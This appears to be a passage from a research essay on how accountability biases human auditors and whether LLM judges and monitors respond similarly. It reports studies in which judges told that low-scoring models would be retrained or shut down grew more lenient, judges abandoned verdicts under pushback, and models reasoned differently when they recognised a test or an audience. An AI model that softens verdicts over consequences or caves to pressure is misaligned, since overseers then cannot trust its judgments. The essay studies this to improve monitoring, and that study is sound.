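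To test this, Kennedy chose one bias of each kind. The first, recency, is the tendency to give too much weight to the evidence seen last. An auditor who reads good news about a company and then bad news will rate it lower than one who reads the same items in the opposite order. Kennedy classed recency as effort-related because a person can go back and reconsider the earlier items. The other was the curse of knowledge. People who know how something turned out find it hard to ignore that knowledge, for instance when they estimate what someone without it would have predicted.

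Having to justify their judgments eliminated recency bias among business students, as the rule predicts. Professional auditors showed no recency bias even when they didn't have to justify their judgments, possibly because their daily work had already made checking a habit. The curse of knowledge persisted in both groups, with or without accountability.

Dilution looks like an information-related bias, because the students who thought hardest about Robert made plenty of effort but applied it to irrelevant facts. Kennedy's rule would therefore predict that accountability does not cure dilution, which is what Hoffman and Patton found. The rule doesn't explain why accountability made dilution worse in students, unless we add that extra effort can magnify an error in deciding what is relevant.

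Other ways of making auditors go over the evidence also reduce recency bias. Cushing and Ahlawat (1996), in *Mitigation of Recency Bias in Audit Judgment*, found that documentation reduced it. Ashton and Kennedy (2002), in *Eliminating recency with self‐review*, found the bias in junior auditors judging whether a company could stay in business, and eliminated it by having them review their own work. Self-review doesn't require anybody else to read the result, which suggests that an audience is not essential and that accountability may remove the bias mainly by sending people back to the earlier evidence.

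These experiments measured whether the order of the evidence changed the judgment, not sensitivity or the criterion. The order has no bearing on whether a company is sound, so removing its influence should reduce some random error and improve sensitivity a little. But agreement between auditors who saw the evidence in different orders doesn't show that they were right.

### Choosing what is easiest to defend

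People who expect to justify a choice may also pick an option because they can easily give a reason for it. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, had 372 students choose between products. Some students' choices were confidential. Others learned that a booklet would list their choices under their names, that the class would evaluate those choices, and that they might have to justify them.

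One choice was between a six-pack of beer for $1.90 with a quality rating of 65 and another for $2.80 with a rating of 75. Some students also saw a third beer that was clearly worse than one of the two. For example, a $3.10 beer with a rating of 75 costs more than the $2.80 beer and is no better, which gives students something to say in favour of the $2.80 beer. The table shows how many chose the $2.80 beer.

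| Beers on offer | Confidential | Expecting to justify |
|---|---|---|
| $1.90 and $2.80 only | 64% | 73% |
| With a third beer that is worse than the $2.80 one | 67% | 87% |
| With a third beer that is worse than the $1.90 one | 57% | 53% |

Changing the third beer moved the share by 10 percentage points when choices were confidential and by 34 when students expected to justify them. Across both beers and two cars, the effect was on average about 17 points larger when students expected to justify their choices. Being clearly better than another option multiplied a product's odds of being chosen by about 3.2 when choices were confidential and 5.0 when students expected to justify them (calculated from Simonson's statistical model).

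Simonson's explanation is that students could not know how much their classmates cared about price or quality, but anyone would agree that a beer is better than one of the same quality that costs more. That comparison is true and easy to defend, but it has no bearing on whether the extra ten points of quality are worth 90 cents.

Simonson expected students who had to justify their choices to favour middle options too, because these seem safe. They did in a pilot study of 147 students, but in the main study they chose middle options about as often as other students did.

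Choices between beers have no right answer, so Simonson measured neither sensitivity nor the criterion. In detection work, the effect of having to justify a decision probably depends on which decision has a ready-made reason. If a forum's policy lists twenty grounds for removing a post and none for keeping one, a moderator who has to justify decisions will find removal easier to defend and may become stricter. If the policy also described harmless uses of violent language, keeping a post would be easier to defend.

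### Explaining a possibility makes it seem likelier

Having to explain why something might be true can make people believe it more. Psychologists call this the explanation effect. In a 1977 experiment by Lee Ross and colleagues, people read a psychiatric patient's case history and then explained why the patient might later have done a particular thing, such as running for political office. They then rated that event as more likely, even when they knew from the start that it was hypothetical.

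A person who has just explained how an event could happen has reasons for it fresh in mind, and none against it. The students who read about Robert did something similar without being asked, by inventing connections between his love life and his grades.

Hammersley, Kadous and Magro (1997), in *Cognitive and Strategic Components of the Explanation Effect*, distinguish a cognitive component of the effect from a strategic one. Asking for the verdict in private might remove a strategic effect, where the reviewer merely wants the verdict to match the explanation, but it won't undo a cognitive one, where writing the explanation changes what the reviewer believes.

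The explanation effect concerns how likely an event seems, and studies can demonstrate it without measuring sensitivity or the criterion. Suppose an auditor has to write down how each client might be committing fraud. If such a story is equally easy to write for every client, all the auditor's estimates of fraud will rise and the auditor will only become stricter. If it is much easier to write for fraudulent companies, their estimates will rise more and sensitivity will improve. A fluent writer, who can tell a plausible story about anybody, is more likely to become stricter without becoming more sensitive. The code review prompt that increased false alarms was also one-sided, because it asked for reasons only when the program was faulty.

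### When strictness is worth its price

Strictness can be reasonable. As Wood points out, an auditor who underestimates the risk of fraud may approve fraudulent accounts, and then face lawsuits and a ruined reputation. Overestimating the risk mostly wastes time on extra checks. Since the first error does far more harm, a sensible auditor should accept many false alarms to avoid it.

Decision theory makes this precise. Let p be the probability of fraud, M the cost of missing a fraud, and F the cost of a false alarm. Flagging the client is worthwhile when the expected cost of passing it is higher:

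p × M > (1 − p) × F

which is the same as

p > F / (F + M)

If a false alarm and a missed fraud are equally bad, the auditor should flag a client when fraud is more likely than not. If a missed fraud is twenty times as bad, the threshold falls to a 1/21 chance of fraud, or about 4.8%. An auditor with good judgment could then raise as many as twenty false alarms for every real fraud caught.

This is a good argument for a low threshold, but Hoffman and Patton asked auditors to estimate the probability of fraud, which does not depend on the cost of missing it. An inflated estimate can cause trouble if somebody else applies the threshold. Suppose the real probability is 3%, the auditor reports 6% to be safe, and a partner flags every client above 4.8%. The partner's threshold already allows for the cost of a missed fraud. By inflating the estimate, the auditor counts that cost again, and the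 firm investigates a client it should have passed.

An auditor's errors also harm other people. A false alarm costs the client money and may damage its reputation, which the auditor may not fully take into account. A missed fraud hurts investors, who may lose far more than the auditor does. The best threshold for everybody could therefore be higher or lower than the one that suits the auditor. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) says more generally that people sometimes cannot agree whether accountability is helping because they sympathise with different parties.

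The cost of a real fraud also doesn't easily explain why the accountable auditors were stricter than the anonymous ones, since both groups judged invented companies and only the prospect of facing a panel differed. The accountable auditors may have been protecting themselves from criticism. More generously, accountability may have made them take the job more seriously. *Understanding Auditors' Sense of Responsibility for Detecting Fraud Within Organizations* (DeZoort and Harrison, 2018) studied 878 auditors and found that accountable ones felt more responsible for detecting fraud.

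The argument from costs does not excuse dilution, because an irrelevant fact stays irrelevant whatever the ratio of costs. A company hiding a fraud can exploit dilution by surrounding the warning signs with favourable but irrelevant news. Eilifsen, Kochetova and Messier (2017), in *Mitigating the Dilution Effect in Auditors' Judgments Using a Frequency Response Mode*, found a partial remedy that doesn't involve accountability. They had some auditors work with frequencies, such as how many companies in a group would be fraudulent, instead of the probability that one company was. This reduced dilution, most clearly when the irrelevant information was favourable, but did not eliminate it.

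## Whether models respond to being held to account

An operator can easily tell a monitor that experts may ask it to defend its answers, as Hoffman and Patton told their auditors. No published experiment seems to have done this and then measured detections and false alarms. But some researchers have told judges that something important depends on their verdicts, and others have disputed judges' verdicts.

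### Telling a judge what depends on its verdict

Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, had three open-weight models judge whether 1,520 chatbot responses were safe or unsafe. They varied only a short passage in the judges' instructions. The neutral version mentioned no consequences. In the other three, the judge read that low-scoring models would be retrained, that low-scoring models would be permanently shut down, or that high-scoring models would be released to millions of people. Each judge rated every response under all four versions, for a total of 18,240 judgments.

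Gupta and colleagues expected the first two consequences to make the judges lenient and the third to make them strict. They report that the judges were more lenient in all three cases, with the share of responses they called unsafe falling by an average of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points. The largest shift was in a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which flagged 33.1% of the subtly harmful responses on HarmBench under neutral instructions and 23.3% when told that high scores would lead to release.

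The detailed results are weaker than these averages suggest. The table averages the published rates for the two safety benchmarks across all three judges and all three consequences, with equal weights.

| Benchmark | Harmful flagged, neutral | Harmful flagged, consequences stated | Harmless flagged, neutral | Harmless flagged, consequences stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 61.1% | 57.0% | 5.9% | 4.6% |
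| WildGuard | 58.7% | 57.7% | 2.1% | 2.3% |

With the consequences, the judges flagged less content on HarmBench, both harmful and harmless. Their sensitivity (d′) stayed at about 1.85, while their criterion for flagging (c) rose from 0.64 to 0.75. Almost nothing changed on WildGuard. Averaged over both benchmarks, the shifts for each judge and consequence range from 0.3 to 2.6 points, smaller than the reported averages.

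Gupta and colleagues count 58 of 72 comparisons as lenient, but this includes ties. The detailed results show 46 falls, 16 rises and 10 ties. These comparisons aren't independent. All three consequences are compared with the same neutral run, so if the judge happened to be strict in that run, all three would look lenient. The study also had no control passage that mentioned a safety audit without consequences, so the extra text alone might explain part of the shift.

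Gupta and colleagues report that the judge's reasoning never mentioned the consequences. They searched DeepSeek-R1's reasoning in 4,560 judgments for a set of keywords, found no matches, and concluded that reading a judge's reasoning can't reveal this bias. But the search may have failed. The keywords included "consequence", "production" and "permanently", and it would be odd if thousands of passages about harmful text never used the word "consequence" in any sense.

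The judge was told about consequences for the model being judged, which is different from being told that somebody would check the judge's own verdicts.

### Disputing a verdict

In *Jagged Judges* (2026), researchers at Meta asked nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for verdicts on tasks such as recognising toxic text, then challenged each model for up to ten rounds. In the scripted challenges, the researchers expressed mild doubt, argued the opposite case, claimed expert authority, or cited three invented independent reviewers who disagreed. In the hardest version, another language model wrote each challenge in response to the conversation so far.

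Trivial changes, such as asking again, reversed 2% to 9% of verdicts. Scripted pressure reversed 25% to 71%, and the persuading model reversed 62% to 91%. Where the right answer was known, 56% to 63% of the reversals under scripted pressure were for the worse, as were 70% of those caused by the persuading model.

Even so, the judges may have been more likely to abandon a wrong verdict than a right one. Suppose a judge is right in 70 cases out of 100, and pressure reverses 24 of its right verdicts and 16 of its wrong ones. The judge has abandoned 34% of its right verdicts and 53% of its wrong ones, so it could still partly tell them apart. But because it started with more right verdicts than wrong ones, 60% of the changes are for the worse, and its accuracy drops to 62%.

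Judges tended to become stricter under pressure when they answered yes or no, and more lenient when they gave a score from 1 to 5.

Reasoning may have made the judges steadier. The three that reasoned before answering kept 79% to 81% of their verdicts on average, compared with 42% to 70% for the other six. The closest comparison is between two versions of Grok 4.1, which kept 81% with reasoning and 65% without. The experiment wasn't designed to test this, and a steadier judge isn't necessarily more accurate.

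The researchers chose borderline cases. On an ordinary sample from WildGuard, the share of verdicts reversed by scripted pressure was 5 to 13 percentage points lower, but the persuader did about as well as it had on the borderline cases. They didn't put people under the same pressure, so the results can't show whether models give way more easily than human reviewers.

How a disagreement is presented also affects whether models change their answers. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) collected multiple-choice questions on which two models disagreed. In one condition, a user replied to a model with the other model's full argument. In another, the model saw both answers side by side and had to pick the more accurate one. On average, eight models adopted the opposing answer 56.1% of the time after a rebuttal and 43.6% of the time as judges. Only GPT-4o mini adopted it more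 often as a judge.

The models were right about half the time, so their choices to keep or give up an answer can be scored like a monitor's verdicts. In the table, giving up a wrong answer counts as a detection and giving up a right one counts as a false alarm. The values of d′ and c are calculated from the average rates.

| How the model met the other answer | Gave up a right answer | Gave up a wrong answer | d′ | c |
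|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side, as a judge | 31.1% | 55.7% | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| Full argument, as a rebuttal | 45.2% | 66.4% | 0.54 | −0.15 |
| Answer only, formally worded | 16.4% | 31.7% | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| "The answer should be C" | 75.7% | 92.9% | 0.77 | −1.08 |

The criterion differs by 1.8 units between the last two rows, although neither challenge includes any reasons. Sensitivity changes much less. The wording of a challenge mostly affected how readily the models changed their answers, and had little effect on whether the answers they abandoned were right or wrong.

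In 100 such disputes, comparing the answers side by side would add about 12 correct answers, a full rebuttal about 11, and a bare assertion about 9. Kim and Khashabi recommend reframing a dispute as an evaluation in a new session. The gain is modest, but the model also switches away from fewer correct answers.

### Extra effort

People who expect to justify a judgment often work harder at it. A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token, so it can compute more only by writing more. If accountability has a similar effect on models, it should make their reasoning longer, and the benefit should disappear when reasoning length is held fixed.

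*Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) supports the first prediction. When the prompt presented problems as a test instead of an everyday request, gpt-oss-20b's hidden reasoning was about 41% longer. The model's accuracy rose by 2 percentage points at medium effort and 12 at high effort, though each condition had only 50 problems. Nobody seems to have tested the second prediction.

*AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (Covas and Hidalgo Toledo, 2026) comes closest to testing the effect of an expected audience. In it, GPT-5.2 agents debated whether AI is conscious. Agents wrote longer messages when they believed that university researchers were their audience but were not monitoring them. Monitoring didn't lengthen the messages, but the agents' vocabulary became more varied over the debate, by 24.9% when researchers were monitoring and 22.2% when an automated auditor was. Covas and Hidalgo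 Toledo interpret the difference between these figures as sensitivity to who is watching, but it is small and there were only 20 debates per condition. The debate question also has no agreed answer, so the experiment can't show whether an audience makes a model more accurate.

### Fear of blame

Models learn from text in which people become cautious when they might be blamed. A model could reproduce this pattern without fearing anything or having a career to protect. If a monitor has learned the pattern, it should flag more posts after being told that missed threats will be traced back to it.

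The leniency in *Context Over Content* doesn't refute this, because the judge itself was not at risk. Removing blame is a more useful test. *MIRA* (2026) examines medical answers in English and Chinese, including how much models oversimplify them. If models oversimplify because they have learned to avoid liability, a disclaimer that the user accepts the risk should improve their answers. In English the disclaimer made the answers slightly worse, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and in Chinese it had no clear effect. This is only weak evidence against learned caution, because the disclaimer might have reminded the models of the risk.

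A stern tone doesn't reliably make models more careful either. *RAudit* (2026) compared polite and authoritative criticism of models' answers. For most models, authoritative criticism increased what the paper calls "paranoia" more than it improved the answers.

### Conforming to a known audience

If models conform, their scores should move towards whatever they believe the reader wants. There is better evidence for this than for fear of blame. *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth* reports that models gave different scores for the tone of financial text when they knew the scores would be used to predict stock returns or earnings. Knowing the purpose made the scores better predictors for periods before the models' knowledge cutoff, but not for later ones. The models had probably drawn on what they already knew about how the companies did, rather than reading the text any better.

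People also adapt to those they answer to, as the advertising staff in *Do the Right Thing* did, but they may do so to gain approval. A model is trained to follow instructions and may treat a reader's stated preference or purpose as another instruction. The strict and lenient roles that Laddha and colleagues gave their judges could have worked this way, without social pressure.

### Defending a position already taken

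Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, tested whether a model tends to keep its own answer. Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city, received advice that supposedly came from another model, and then answered again. The second prompt either showed Gemma's first answer or replaced it with "xx". Researchers can't hide a first answer from people in this way, because people remember what they said.

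Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. It was not merely copying the visible answer, because when the researchers replaced its first answer with the wrong one in a task that asked which of two numbers was even, it switched in 74.5% of trials. Showing the answer also no longer reduced switching when the prompt said that the answer came from another model.

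Gemma overreacted to disagreement as well. Suppose it gives its own answer a probability p, and an adviser who is right with probability q picks the other one. If the two judgments are independent, Gemma's confidence in its first answer should become

p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q]

If Gemma is 90% sure of its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, Gemma's confidence should fall to 79%. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma reacted to disagreement 2.6 times too strongly on average, which would lower its confidence to 63% in this example. A model can therefore be too reluctant to change its own answer and also react too strongly to criticism.

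In Tetlock and colleagues' experiment, taking a position made people's thoughts more one-sided only if they expected to defend it. Gemma stuck to its answers even though nobody was holding it accountable. The two experiments measured different things, but the comparison suggests that a similar result in a model doesn't require accountability.

An operator who wants a second opinion on a flag should therefore ask in a new conversation and leave out the first verdict. Attributing the verdict to another model might be enough, but *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) warns that earlier scores left in a judge's context can compromise later ones.

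### Dilution by irrelevant facts

Nobody seems to have repeated Tetlock and Boettger's dilution experiment with language models. The closest study, *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), is also about students' grades. In it, nine models predicted the grades of 500 students from facts such as study time, sleep and stress. Study time was by far the best guide, correlating at 0.73 with actual grades. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress, and they became less accurate.

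Among the other models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini also got worse with more reasoning when the researchers set the amount, while Qwen3-32B improved. When the models chose how long to reason, most showed no clear trend. Giving them 8 or 16 examples of students with their actual grades largely solved the problem. This resembles the finding that experienced auditors were less swayed by irrelevant information, although the models could also learn from the examples which facts mattered.

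A test of dilution has to compare predictions with and without the irrelevant facts, but Gema and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning and left the weak clues in place. They came closer to such a test with a counting task. The prompt said, for instance, that the reader had an apple and an orange, included as many as five irrelevant statements about probability, and asked how many fruits there were. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little reasoning, but only 85% to 90% of the time with a lot of it. With five irrelevant statements, DeepSeek R1 was right in 70% of its shortest answers and 30% of its longest.

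The models' reasoning showed them trying to use every piece of information they had been given, as Tetlock and Boettger's students may have done.

*Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that when prompts contained distractors, longer reasoning was associated with lower accuracy for every model and benchmark tested. Without distractors, it was associated with higher accuracy on two of the four benchmarks. But both this study and part of Gema and colleagues' study sorted each model's answers by length, so the longer reasoning may not have caused the errors. A model may write more because it is already confused.

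Some kinds of irrelevant material now mislead models less than they did. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that irrelevant sentences sharply reduced accuracy on school arithmetic problems, and that telling the model to ignore them helped. Gema and colleagues report that newer reasoning models stay accurate on the same test even when they reason at length. In RSNA's *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs*, a researcher who gave models misleading prompts about medical cases suggests that models may discount conspicuous but irrelevant details more easily than other kinds of bias.

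The effect in people also depends on how the evidence is presented. *Fooling Yourself* (2026) cites a 2004 study by LaBella and Koehler in which people largely ignored neutral evidence when they revised their beliefs one item at a time. A fair comparison would have to present the facts to people and models in the same way. It would also have to test them when they expect a review, since the question for monitors is whether that expectation makes dilution worse.

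### The same error from different causes

Models might resemble people because they learn to imitate them from text in which people defend their opinions and please their audiences. Developers then train many models further on human preferences. The resemblance might also come from how models generate text, since an irrelevant fact or an earlier answer in the prompt can affect the verdict even if the model has no motive.

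Neither explanation fits all the results. Gemma's tendency to stick to its answer disappeared when the prompt showed the same answer but attributed it to another model, so having the answer in the prompt can't be the whole cause. Imitation fits this result better, because people in ordinary text tend to stick to what they themselves have said. But imitating people who fear blame wouldn't obviously make judges stricter with yes-or-no answers and more lenient with a five-point scale. *Jagged Judges* suggests a mechanical reason for that difference, since scores can drift gradually while a yes-or-no verdict has to change all at once.

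Errors in the same direction may therefore need different remedies. Auditors who were held accountable became stricter, and so did code reviewers who had to explain and fix faults. The auditors may have been protecting their reputations, so reassuring them might help. The code review prompt explained only what to do after a "no", so the sensible first step is to rewrite the prompt.

### Turning human remedies into prompts

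Three of the conditions that help people can be written into a monitor's instructions.

The first is an audience whose views are unknown. An operator could tell the monitor that a reviewer will read its verdict, without revealing whether the reviewer prefers strictness or leniency. This seems to be untested. The closest test is the comparison in *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth*, where the models that didn't know how their scores would be used avoided the bias. That result is a reason to leave out the purpose, but it doesn't show that adding a reviewer with unknown views helps.

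The notice that a model will be held to account can go before or after the post it has to judge. In an ordinary left-to-right model, the internal values for each word depend only on that word and the ones before it, so the notice can change how the model represents the post only if it comes first. If the notice comes after, the model can still refer back to the post while it writes its answer. Gupta and colleagues put their statement of consequences first, but did not compare the two positions.

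Brown and colleagues partly tested the effect of scrutinizing a judge's process. They required the judge to cite an observation for each requirement, which barely reduced the share of correct verdicts that a reviewer's note overturned. But they gave the judge no indication that anyone would check how it reached its verdicts. Human forecasters also had months of feedback to learn from, while a deployed model usually retains nothing from a review unless the operator adds it to later prompts or retrains the model.

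A direct experiment would need four prompts that vary whether the monitor is told a reviewer will check its verdict and whether it is asked for an explanation. Prompts without the reviewer notice should include a neutral sentence of the same length instead. The experimenter would record how much the monitor reasons and compare detection rates at the same false alarm rate. If the notice helped only when it lengthened the reasoning, operators could ask for more reasoning without mentioning a reviewer.
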